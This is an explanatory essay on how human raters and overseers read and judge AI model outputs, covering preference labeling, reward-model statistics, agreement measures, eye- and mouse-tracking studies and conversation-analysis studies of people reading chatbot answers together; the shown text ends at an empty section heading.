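# How human raters and overseers read AI model outputs on a screen, alone and together

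## Who reads model outputs, on what screens, and what is recorded

Human evaluation of AI systems means reading what a model has produced and recording a judgement of it. Most of these models are large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt, or products built on them, such as chatbots and agents that carry out tasks. Developers use the judgements to train a model toward answers that people prefer, and researchers use them to find out how good a finished model is. A rater (many papers say annotator or labeler) is a person who labels, scores or compares outputs for either purpose. An overseer is a person who reads outputs to approve, stop, correct or investigate work that a model is doing for someone.

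Some raters are crowdworkers who sign up online for a few dollars, some work for data companies, and some are students who take part once for course credit.

### Four reading jobs

The best documented job is the preference comparison, in which a rater reads two or more answers to one prompt and says which is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and to how easily such choices fit a probability model. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues asked some of their Indian data workers whether comparing or scoring answers was easier. Most chose comparing, because it did not make them examine every aspect of an answer.

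Scoring means judging one answer against fixed criteria. The same workers gave each answer 0 to 2 points for language and 0 to 2 for how well it met the request, and marked yes or no for invented content. They had to search the web to check for invented content, which slowed the work. Some projects combine scoring with comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a platform on which raters first score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare answers side by side.

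An agent's output is harder to lay out on a screen because its transcript records messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results over many steps. *PADMÉ* (2026) has raters compare two agent conversations on one named criterion. Under its instructions, a conversation that fails its task can still win on that criterion. The tool results, the list of tools and the policy the agent had to follow are hidden until raters click to open them, which the instructions describe as unnecessary for most pairs. Two raters can therefore give the same label after reading different amounts of evidence.

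In the remaining job, an overseer allows or blocks an action before it runs. The screen shows the proposed step, such as a command that would delete files or an email about to be sent. A careless approval takes effect at once, whereas a single careless label in a dataset of thousands does little harm because other labels can outweigh it.

### One comparison, from prompt to click

For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people on the crowdworking site Prolific and paid each one $3 to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of answers. In one pair, the prompt asks for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One answer asks whether the person has in mind something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other says that people have put mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments in beef patties, claims that the most interesting thing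 about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and ends by offering more recipes.

Before starting, the rater reads instructions that include good and bad examples. The screen then shows the prompt and two answers, each randomly assigned to a side. The rater reads as much as seems necessary, clicks the answer that seems more helpful, and picks a reason from a short menu (more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, other). The next pair then appears, and the rater can't return to the previous one.

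The rater in this example chose the mayonnaise answer.

In a typical preference dataset, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the entry for this event would contain the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Anyone who opens the file later can see that the rater preferred the mayonnaise answer to the marinade answer, but not that the rater lingered on the remark about weapons. De Langis and colleagues know this only because their screen blurred all text until the mouse passed over it. An ordinary entry also wouldn't show whether the rater finished reading the rejected answer, hesitated, talked it over with someone or used outside help. The annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could consult search engines and other language models while they judged, but an entry with only a prompt and two answers has no place for what they found.

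De Langis and colleagues complain that most language datasets record the final label but not the process behind it. Mouse tracking captures some of how people read, as does the combined gaze and mouse tracking in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), but both are research instruments.

Many projects store more than the rater's choice, though how much more varies widely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with optional notes. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators recorded a choice on each of seven dimensions, an overall preference and a confidence level, but wrote no reasons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) required a written reason for every item and tracked the time spent, partly to weed out rushed work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlighted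 the passages they liked and disliked before choosing. Highlights probably come closest to showing how raters read the output. A written reason is useful, but the rater writes it after deciding, and it may be tidier than the actual basis for the choice.

### A phone in India and a browser window in Estonia

*PARIKSHA*, by Watts and colleagues, compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. The raters were native speakers who worked on smartphones, supplied by the data company KARYA with a focus on rural and marginalized communities. The app showed a question and two answers without the models' names, and the worker chose the better answer or a tie, then recorded a spoken justification of 20 to 35 seconds. Because the screens were small, the researchers told the models to stay within 300 words, and they cut answers where necessary. Three workers judged each item and the majority decided, with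 a three-way split counted as a tie. Workers spent about five minutes on each item and earned ten rupees for it.

The Estonian display held far more text. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) used Label Studio, a general annotation tool, to show two conversations side by side, headed "Model A" and "Model B". Each column contained two prompts and two answers. Below the columns, raters saw definitions of the criteria and a row of checkboxes (A, B or tie) for each one. The criteria were, in order, fluency, grammar, following successive instructions, usefulness or correctness (depending on the task), and overall preference. Seventy-four computer science students completed 24 pairs each, and the median student took 2 hours and 24 minutes, or about six minutes a pair.

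Dorkin and colleagues also ran a public web page where visitors typed any prompt and voted between two anonymous answers. The page had gathered about 15,000 votes after nine months. Like the students, these voters saw two answers side by side, but they were lay users who chose their own questions, so their votes are evidence about a different kind of reader.

### From clicks to a reward model

*PARIKSHA* and *EstLLM* used the judgements to rank models, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgements to change a model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version in four steps. Raters rank outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority. They then train a reward model on the results, which scores each output to predict which one people would prefer. Finally, they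 adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

The reward model scores outputs in place of the raters, who could never read everything the language model writes in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI system behind the classic recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Later recipes still rely on people's choices between two texts, but they have many more stages, and some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the stored pairs.

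To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a statistics paper of 1952. Suppose answer A has the score $s_A$ and answer B the score $s_B$. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

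Equal scores give 0.50. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88, three points 0.95.

Training works in the opposite direction, from recorded choices to scores. The reward model scores both answers in each stored pair, and the penalty is $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$. Suppose the rater preferred the mayonnaise answer, but an untrained reward model scores the marinade answer two points higher. The model has given the rater's choice a probability of 0.12, and the penalty is 2.13. If training changes the scores until the mayonnaise answer is two points higher, the penalty falls to 0.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) correctly calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

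The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, and a score by itself does not measure quality. The formula also places each answer on a single scale. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, whether all ten waver but lean toward A or seven firmly want A and three firmly want B. The fit cannot separate good reasons from bad ones either. If raters reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, a well-fitted reward model will too.

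### What agreement figures can show

Because nobody can look up the correct preference, projects often check raters against one another. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs.

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 picks A** | 45 | 15 |
| **Rater 1 picks B** | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that would happen even if neither of them read a word. Each picks A 60 times in 100, so by luck alone they would both pick A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the pairs and both pick B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes 0.52. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that they actually filled:

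$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used when labels are missing and on scales where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

The chance term can change kappa a lot even when raw agreement stays the same. If the two raters had both picked A 65 times and both picked B 5 times, with the same 15 disagreements in each direction, raw agreement would still be 0.70, but kappa would drop to about 0.06. That can happen when A is always the same strong model and wins most pairs. In *PARIKSHA*, raters also agreed on 70% of comparisons, but their Fleiss' kappa was 0.54. This implies chance agreement of only about 0.35, roughly what three evenly used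 options would produce.

A low kappa means that knowing one rater's label is of little help in guessing another's, beyond knowing which option is popular. It cannot identify the cause, which may be that the raters skimmed, the instructions were vague, the two answers were equally good, or the raters want different things. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters are supposed to reproduce the designers' judgement or report facts, but not when they are supposed to represent the varied preferences of a population. This seems right, and it means that a low kappa can indicate a fault in the first kind of project and real differences in preference in the second.

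Raters disagree with each other partly because individual raters change their own choices. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The sample was small, and participants were giving personal preferences, so a changed choice was not an error. Still, two raters are unlikely to agree with each other much more often than each agrees with their own earlier choices. Even a high kappa doesn't show that raters are right, because they may both accept the same fluent mistake.

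### One monitor, a video call, or many separate screens

All these figures assume that the raters judged apart. Whether they did depends on who was looking at what.

Several people sitting at one monitor can point at a line, read it aloud, argue about it, and watch where the others look. Usually one of them holds the mouse. Remote screen sharing shows the same picture to people in different places. They can still talk, but they can't point at the screen with a finger for the others to see, and the person sharing normally decides when to scroll. Both arrangements count as a shared screen and allow joint reading, in which people inspect the same output and form a view of it together. Video studies of pairs at a screen cover this kind of work.

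In most rating work, many raters see the same layout, but each works alone. Three KARYA workers judged each item, and the app collected a separate answer and voice recording from each. The Estonian students each worked through their own batch of 24 pairs. Since 100 batches covered all 2,400 pairs, apparently no pair had more than one reader, so agreement between raters can't be calculated.

Raters who work alone at a screen can still discuss their work with others. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT labelers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic kept a Slack channel open for hard cases in an early RLHF project. In *Not What, But How* (2026), two annotators separately checked 150 samples in spreadsheets, choosing "correct" or "incorrect" from a drop-down beside each model-assigned label. They then met the researchers to resolve their disagreements.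 This is a simple form of adjudication, the process of turning conflicting labels into one. A dataset that keeps only the resolved label doesn't show whether the two annotators agreed from the start or one of them gave way.

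## How one rater reads two answers on a screen

Three recent studies recorded how raters read, which their labels don't show. De Langis and colleagues tracked crowdworkers as they compared answers. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) studied graduates in a laboratory. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* followed crowdworkers as they chatted with models about topics they had chosen. None of these studies observed a data company's trained staff, who may read differently.

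### Following the eye and following the cursor

A reader's eyes stop on a word for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump (a saccade), taking in nothing new during the jump. An eye tracker records where each fixation lands and how long it lasts, and software assigns it to the nearest word. Researchers can then add up the time a reader spent on a word or count the words that got no fixation. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic analysis of targeted regressions during reading*, found that 5% to 20% of saccades go backward, so looking back is ordinary and doesn't necessarily mean the reader is in doubt.

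*To Words and Beyond* (2026) calls eye tracking the gold standard for measuring reading times, because people can read fairly naturally while the device records where and when they look in fine detail. On a screen full of text, however, the recorded positions tend to drift up or down, so a fixation can be recorded on the wrong line. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had to write a rule to correct for this, and they replaced two participants whose recordings were too poor to use.

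Eye trackers are also expensive, and participants usually have to come to a laboratory. Mouse tracking for reading, the blurred-text method that de Langis and colleagues used, runs in an ordinary browser. The reader drags a small clear patch along the lines, and software calculates a reading time for each word from the pointer's path. Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024), tested the method on English texts for which eye-tracking data already existed. Its reading times correlated well with the eye-tracking times, and better than those from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to bring up each new word. Participants sometimes stopped on single words, much as eyes do, and sometimes moved the pointer steadily, slowing down where the text got difficult.

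People seem to understand what they read this way, at least in short texts. In *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, Popescu and Nisioi (2025) had five people read single sentences through a patch 102 pixels wide, and the readers answered about 88.5% of the comprehension questions correctly. Their average times per word ranged from 436 to 604 milliseconds, so a long reading time can come from a slow reader as well as from a hard text.

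Neither method measures attention directly. A reader can stare at a word while thinking about something else, or leave the pointer on it and look away. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) calls the mouse measure "reveal time" to distinguish it from the time the eyes spend on a word. A missing fixation doesn't prove that the reader missed the word, since readers take in many short, predictable words without looking straight at them. Researchers learn even less from an ordinary pointer on an unblurred page. *An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data* (2015) lists three habits that earlier research had found among people reading search results: moving the pointer along the line with the eyes, moving it down the page with them, and leaving it in place to mark a result.

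### What 300 crowdworkers did with 1,000 pairs

De Langis and colleagues' dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three of the crowdworkers. The pairs came from the "helpful" part of a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, and the remaining answers averaged about 136 words, with a maximum of 338. They asked participants to read as normally as possible and told them they could re-read anything.

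Raters counted as reading a section (the prompt or one of the answers) if their pointer spent at least one second in it, and as re-reading it if they came back after visiting another section. They re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they chose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected answer in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Few raters re-read in every trial or in none. About 18% of the reading paths contained a loop, in which the rater went back and forth between the two answers.

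The reported average of 2.47 moves between sections doesn't fit easily with the re-reading rates, which imply about 2.9. A rater who visits all three sections makes at least two moves, and every re-read section adds at least one more. Either raters fairly often spent less than a second on one section, or the two counts use different thresholds.

The findings on skipped words probably matter more to anyone who uses the labels. Raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. On a stricter measure, which counts a word only if the pointer rests on it for at least 160 milliseconds, raters covered 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompts. They didn't necessarily leave the other 45% of each answer unread, because people don't linger on words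 like "a" and "the". But small words occur throughout a text, so they can't explain why raters skipped more toward the end.

Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.25. If the two options were used equally often, that means two raters picked the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while raters who disagreed were more likely to have looped. Those who disagreed also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and made slightly more moves (2.56 against 2.42).

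These differences are small. If the test for re-reading used all of the roughly 3,000 judgements, its result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The tests also somewhat overstate significance because they treat every pair of raters as independent, although each item contributes three overlapping pairs and each rater appears in ten trials. De Langis and colleagues suggest that developers could flag raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. That may be useful across a large dataset, but re-reading is too weak a signal to reveal much about any single label.

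Re-reading goes with agreement between raters, while looping, which is a kind of re-reading, goes with disagreement. A plausible explanation is that one return visit settles most comparisons, and raters keep switching when the answers are close in quality. Close pairs would make raters slower and more likely to disagree, however they read. The researchers found no relation between how similar two answers were and how much raters re-read them. However, they measured similarity with a language model that compares meaning, and two answers can be almost identical in meaning while one has a wrong number in it, so it is still unknown whether the raters were facing close calls.

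### Does the second look confirm the choice or make it?

When raters re-read anything, 74% of them went back to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a final check before submitting, but the recording captures only the click, so it doesn't show when the rater decided. A rater who was still undecided could have gone back, noticed something good and chosen the answer because of it, and the pointer would have followed the same path.

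The recorded re-reading might also have a simpler explanation. In this set-up, raters use the pointer both to read and to click the button. A rater who has finished reading might rest it on the preferred answer for a second before clicking, and the software would record that as re-reading.

Some indirect evidence bears on whether looking at an answer last is enough to tip a rater's choice. If it were, the answer that people normally read second should win more often. Raters showed no bias toward either position, which counts a little against the idea, assuming that most of them started with the first answer. But *Going Deep and Far* describes an experiment on learning from text in which readers' comprehension improved when software guessed from their gaze that their minds had wandered and prompted them to reread a passage. Rereading can evidently change what a person knows about a text, so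 it probably sometimes changes which text they prefer.

An experiment could test whether returning to an answer makes raters more likely to choose it. It would send raters back to a randomly selected answer before they choose, then count how often they choose that answer. None of the three studies did this, so they show only that raters tend to return to the answer they choose.

### What blur and short answers leave open

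Blurring the text almost certainly changes how people read it. On a normal screen, a rater can see that an answer ends in a list or a block of code and jump straight there, but with blurred text the rater has to uncover the ending word by word, which makes it easier to give up. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, 20 people mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven complained that it slowed them down, while eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate. Earlier psychology experiments with the method mostly used one or two sentences, so its good record there doesn't guarantee that people read two 136-word answers through a small moving window as they otherwise would.

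The amount of skipping in PreferRead may therefore be higher than in ordinary rating work. Raters probably still skip some text in ordinary work, because *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, which didn't blur anything, also found that readers of long answers concentrated on the early part.

Another problem is that PreferRead's answers are old. In 2022 a chatbot could drift off topic and start describing mayonnaise as a weapon, and a rater could reject that answer after two lines without missing much. Newer models tend to write long answers that stay fluent to the end, with fewer obvious mistakes. Raters might read further when neither answer looks clearly worse early on, or they might get tired sooner. PreferRead can't be used to find out which, because even its longest answer would not be unusually long today.

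### Graduates at an eye tracker

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people at a 27-inch monitor, using an eye tracker that took 60 samples a second. All the participants had at least a master's degree. The texts came from OASST1, a public dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The researchers selected 360 prompts and, for each, the two answers furthest apart in the volunteers' ranking. They divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three participants. Each participant had to judge the answers to 30 prompts and could skip prompts they felt unqualified for.

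Participants read the prompt, read and rated one answer, did the same with the other, and then said which they preferred. The screen never showed both answers together, and participants couldn't go back and forth between them, so this study can't confirm or contradict PreferRead on re-reading. The answers were short, averaging 58 words.

Readers spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, and fixated more often on the words in rejected answers. The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants never fixated on 51% of the words. The similarity to the 45% left blurred in PreferRead doesn't mean much, because readers can take in a word next to the one they fixate on, which a blurred display mostly prevents.

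In this analysis, "preferred" and "rejected" refer to the original volunteers' ranking, which the participants' own choices matched in only 58% of trials. The result is therefore about how people read answers that someone else had ranked low, and it doesn't show that people slow down over answers they dislike.

The texts also differed. The preferred answers were much longer, and a long answer leaves more room for skimming, which lowers the average time per word. The researchers ran the same comparison on reading times predicted by a language model trained on other people's eye movements. The model's only input was the wording of each answer, and it was not choosing between them, but it also predicted longer first fixations on the rejected answers, by about as much as in the human data. For total time per word, it predicted a bit more than half of the human difference. At least part of the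 effect probably comes from the text and has little to do with judging.

### Gaze and mouse in live chats

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, published in June 2026, comes closer to everyday use. Workers on Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk picked topics from a list of Wikipedia titles and asked at least three questions about each. Answers came from four models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 695 tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and said which was better. In another 641, they saw one answer at a time. Workers had to scroll to read answers that were too long for their box. About ten times a second, software used the worker's webcam to estimate which character they were looking at and recorded the position of the mouse.

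Webcam eye tracking is much cruder than laboratory eye tracking, so the researchers used large type to compensate. They accepted anyone whose calibration reached 70% accuracy. They dropped 24 of the original 83 workers, partly for looking at too little of the text or writing weak summaries of their conversations.

Answer length changed how the remaining 59 people read. They read short answers quickly and then went back over them. On long ones, they moved forward slowly and spent a larger share of their time near the top. They also read the left answer faster than the right. These are averages, and individual reading paths varied enormously. Some people read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and one group barely read the answer.

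The mouse followed the eyes closely on long answers but only loosely on short ones, apparently because people had to move the pointer into the box to scroll. Mouse movement is therefore a better substitute for camera-based eye tracking on long answers, which people are also most likely to read only in part.

The researchers then tried to predict which answer a worker preferred. Models given only the text got about 55% right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge the pairs without any training on them, got 53%. A statistical model that also used gaze and mouse features reached 64%. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and to 61% without the mouse data. How far a worker had read into an answer was one of the useful features. The further they read, the more likely they were to prefer that answer, although the effect leveled off among workers who had read very little or nearly everything.

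The 64% accuracy is probably too high. The researchers chose the 50 best features by fitting a model to all 695 comparisons, including the ones they later tested on, so the choice of features was already influenced by the test data. When they used every feature, accuracy was 61%. Some features also cover the whole session, including the time spent filling in the rating, so the mouse movements may partly reflect a decision the person had already made. Even if the 64% is correct, the prediction is wrong for more than a third of comparisons.

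Still, the predictions were useful for training. The researchers used them to adjust eight small language models and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text and mouse movement raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for text alone. Adding webcam gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, and the researchers suspect that the model had fitted noise in that data.

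### Where the three studies can be compared

| | de Langis and colleagues | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 300 crowdworkers | 24 graduates | 59 crowdworkers |
| Display | both answers, blurred | one answer at a time | both answers, or one at a time |
| Instrument | mouse | laboratory eye tracker | webcam and mouse |
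| Whose preference | the reader's own | earlier volunteers' | the reader's own |
| Preferred answers got | more re-reading, fewer skipped words | less time per word | more total time, reading further in |

The results in the bottom row appear to conflict because the studies measured different things. A person who reads more of an answer can spend more time on it in total but less on each word. The two studies that used the reader's own choice both found that people read more of the answer they prefer. Both also found that the beginnings of longer answers get more attention than the ends. Their agreement on this is more convincing because only one of them blurred the text.

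Both studies removed some of the people or trials with the least reading. De Langis and colleagues excluded trials in which the rater had covered less than 10% of the words (1.9% of all trials), because some people may have clicked ahead by accident. A rating project that doesn't track reading would keep the labels from such trials.

### A label for the whole answer

Because a reward model gives an entire answer one score, a rater's choice counts in favor of everything in the preferred answer, including any part the rater never reached.

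Suppose someone asks how to clean a moldy bathroom. One answer begins with clear, friendly steps but ends by recommending a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. The other is dull but correct throughout. A rater reads two thirds of the friendly answer, likes it and chooses it. The dataset now records a human preference for the dangerous answer, which the rater would have rejected if they had read to the end.

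This becomes a serious problem if most raters stop early, because the quality of endings then has little influence on the labels, and the reward model gets few examples of bad endings being marked down. Training a language model on that reward model's scores would then do less to improve its endings. None of the three studies tested this, but it follows from how the training works if raters skip endings as regularly as PreferRead suggests.

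Skipping part of an answer is sometimes harmless. If an answer misunderstands the question in its first line, the rest is unlikely to make up for it, so a rater who stops there saves time and loses almost nothing. That may be why raters skipped more of the answers they rejected. Skipping the end of a chosen answer is more worrying, because the rater is then endorsing text they haven't read.

De Langis and colleagues found that raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%), and inferred that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the labels. But agreement is a poor test of quality, because two raters who both stop reading before a serious error can agree and both miss it. A better test would be to plant a serious error in the last lines of some answers and count how many raters catch it.

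The same researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. This would probably get raters to read to the end, though it would make every comparison slower and more expensive. Projects could also record how far down each answer the rater scrolled. If a rater never scrolled to a paragraph, they didn't read it, and a developer could leave that comparison out or send it to someone else. Scrolling past a paragraph doesn't prove that the rater read it, however.

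## How people read a model's output together at one screen

A rater who reads alone shows little of what they are looking at, so researchers have needed eye trackers and blurred text to find out. Two people reading at one screen have to keep each other informed, and a camera and a microphone pick up most of what they say and do. Some sociologists have spent decades learning how to analyze such recordings, but they have hardly ever filmed raters. The most useful evidence therefore comes from studies of archaeologists, a courtroom, and members of the public trying out a chatbot.

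### Watching the same few seconds many times

Ethnomethodology is the study of the ordinary methods people use to make sense of what they are doing together. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel developed it from the 1950s on. Harvey Sacks and others later applied the same ideas to talk, in a branch called conversation analysis. Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI in situated action* that both deal with things people do so routinely that they no longer notice them, such as taking turns.

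Researchers record people, ideally doing something they would have done anyway, and transcribe the recording in detail, which is slow work. They time silences to a tenth of a second and mark the words on which voices overlap. Some also note gaze, hand movements and the path of the mouse pointer. They pay more attention to how each person responded to what came just before than to what people say about it afterward. For example, if one person says "shall we go on?" and the other scrolls down, both can see that the scrolling is the answer.

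Researchers go through recordings together, in what they call data sessions, to guard against fanciful interpretations. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) held three sessions for *(Computer) Vision in Action*, a paper about two short clips. They corrected the transcripts and debated what the people in the clips were doing until all five authors agreed.

### Dirt, a color chart and a map

The most influential idea in work on shared looking comes from the anthropologist Charles Goodwin. In *Professional Vision* (1994), he argued that members of a profession learn to see what matters in their work through shared practices, and that other people can watch them do it. The practices he described are highlighting, coding and making material representations such as maps. Most of his examples come from a field school where students learn archaeology.

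Highlighting means marking something so that it stands out. When a wooden roof post rots away, it leaves a patch of slightly different color in the soil. An archaeologist who thinks she sees one draws a line around it with a trowel. The people beside her can then see at least the line, if not the patch. Goodwin points out that the line helps others find the patch and makes the post seem more real than the faint stain alone would.

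Coding means fitting what one sees into fixed categories. The students fill in a form on the color, consistency and texture of the dirt, and taste some to judge how sandy it is. For the color, they put a sample on a trowel, squirt it with water and hold it under the holes in a Munsell chart, a standard set of color patches that archaeologists use worldwide. The dirt never looks quite like the glossy patches, and its color often falls between two of them, so two students can disagree about the same dirt even when they use the same chart.

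The form has no place for these difficulties, and Goodwin observes that the finished record typically leaves out the doubts behind each entry, much as a preference dataset leaves out a rater's hesitation. The benefit is that the entries become comparable, because looking at different things through one coding scheme makes equivalent observations possible, according to *Practices of Color Classification in Professional Discourse* (1999). An earlier paper on the same task, *Practices of Color Classification* (Goodwin, 1996), notes that archaeologists have several ways of identifying one color, each designed for a different use. A label for a model's answer also depends on its purpose, since "better" can mean safer in one project and more useful in another.

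Goodwin's example of a material representation is a map of the soil layers on one side of a square hole. Ann, a professor, plots points on graph paper while Sue, her student, measures them with a ruler and tape. Ann asks for the ground surface "over here to about ninety." Sue moves her body and the tape toward the 90 mark. Before Sue has given a number, Ann corrects her, saying she means from where Sue is *to* ninety, not *at* ninety.

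Ann can see Sue starting to give an answer, so she can correct it before Sue has given it. Ann then explains that Sue should measure wherever the slope changes. Sue says "Mmkay" and again moves too far to the right. Ann reaches in and points to a spot where the ground "stops being flat," then to several more.

Sue knew what a change in slope was but couldn't decide what counted as one in this dirt. Her hands showed her difficulty even though she said "Mmkay." Similarly, a rater whose guideline says to mark down "unsupported claims" may know what the phrase means but be unsure whether a particular sentence is one. If they work alone, nobody sees them pick the wrong sentence, and the mistake is found only if someone later checks the labels. Ann was also Sue's teacher, so her corrections carried an authority that a fellow rater's would not.

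### A finger on a television screen

Goodwin's other case is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The prosecution treated the tape as an objective record that needed no interpretation. Defense experts taught the jury a coding scheme based on police training, in which officers escalate force when a suspect is aggressive and de-escalate when he cooperates. One expert used this scheme to divide the beating into ten separate uses of force, with an assessment period after each.

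The scheme moved attention from the officers to King's body. The prosecutor noted that at one point in the tape, King seemed to be getting into position for handcuffing and an officer was reaching for his cuffs. The prosecutor asked whether King's movement was nonaggressive. Sergeant Charles Duke, testifying for the defense, said it was not. He presented a tiny movement by a man lying face down as the beginning of an attack, putting his hand to the screen and pointing to the bend in King's leg and to his buttocks, which he said had "started to rise."

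Goodwin argues that the category, the finger and the image supported one another. The category gave the jurors something to look for, the finger showed them where to look, and the image then appeared to confirm what Duke said. The jury acquitted the officers, although a second jury convicted two of them in a federal trial the following year.

Observers considered Duke the most important witness in the first case, but that doesn't establish that pointing won it. One juror explained that when an event had two reasonable explanations, the instructions required the jury to choose the one that favored innocence. Under that rule, a weaker demonstration might have been enough.

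Something similar could happen when two raters read a chatbot's answer together, though with far less at stake. Suppose one rater points to the word "clearly" and says that the answer is overconfident. The other rater now knows what to look for and where, and will probably find more words like it, while neither of them checks whether the answer is correct.

### Cats, hotdogs and a chatbot

*Can AI explain AI?* (Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to studying how people read a model's output together. The researchers recorded 77 people in 29 sessions, 23 in person and six online, in the third quarter of 2023. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes to figure out how an unfamiliar system worked.

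The left side of the screen showed Artemis, a simulation in which cats move sideways to avoid hotdogs falling from the sky. A cat explodes when a hotdog hits it. Once all the cats are dead, the program breeds a new generation from the most successful ones, and with suitable settings the cats get better at dodging. Participants had a reset button and four sliders for changing the settings. Some settings, such as the population size, were fairly easy to understand, but "Top K" was deliberately obscure.

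Pythia, a chatbot built on GPT-4, was on the right. The researchers had instructed it to help people understand the simulation and supplied it with information such as the source code when a question called for it. The participants were lay users who could ask whatever they liked. They had no guidelines to follow, no second answer to compare and no label to assign.

The published analysis focuses on the six online sessions. Each session had two participants, partly because people working in pairs tend to say what they are thinking. Only one participant in each pair controlled the interface.

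### One mouse and two readers

Wes, who had the mouse, sent Pythia a question. Answers typically took 10 to 30 seconds. While the pair waited, Wes said "mhmm," then moved the pointer to the simulation and stopped at the reset button. He explained that pressing it started the game over, and let go of the mouse to draw circles in the air. Dan nodded and repeated Wes's words, "all over again."

Pythia's answer appeared silently while Dan and Wes were talking, and neither man reacted for several seconds. Dan then asked Wes to scroll so they could see it. Wes was already moving the pointer to the scrollbar, but Dan couldn't have scrolled without him. When two people share one scrollbar, the faster reader has to wait, and a paragraph may scroll away before the slower reader finishes it.

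The person without the mouse can still direct the person who has it by speaking at the right moment. Rudaz and colleagues filmed a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket with a sighted volunteer, who watched through her phone's camera but couldn't move anything. In their wider collection of such pairs, sighted partners repeatedly said "right there" just as the blind person's hand reached the place. The timing matters because the same words, said two seconds later, would have referred to a different spot.

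Wes and Dan now faced a dense block of text, and each had to find out how far the other had read. Both began to mumble. Wes half-voiced phrases from the answer. Dan said that the setting was "like a randomness factor I guess," and Wes said "mhm okay." Klowait and colleagues argue that the mumbling let each man hear that the other was still reading, and roughly where he was in the text.

After they had both looked at the answer in silence for almost seven seconds, Dan read out its closing question about whether they understood the role of mutation in genetic algorithms. He had muttered while reading to himself, but now he spoke clearly and at normal volume for Wes to hear, which moved the pair on from reading to composing a reply. Dan laughed and asked whether they dared claim that they understood. He wasn't sure he did. Wes started to type that they understood to some extent, saying the words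 aloud, and asked for more explanation.

A partner's "okay" can therefore mean very little. An observer who stopped taking notes at the "randomness factor" would have recorded that the two men agreed on what the mutation rate was, but half a minute later both were laughing at the idea that they understood it. Wes let Dan's paraphrase pass and carried on, but conversation analysts can't tell from this whether he thought it was right, had no opinion or was still reading.

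### "AI plays for cats"

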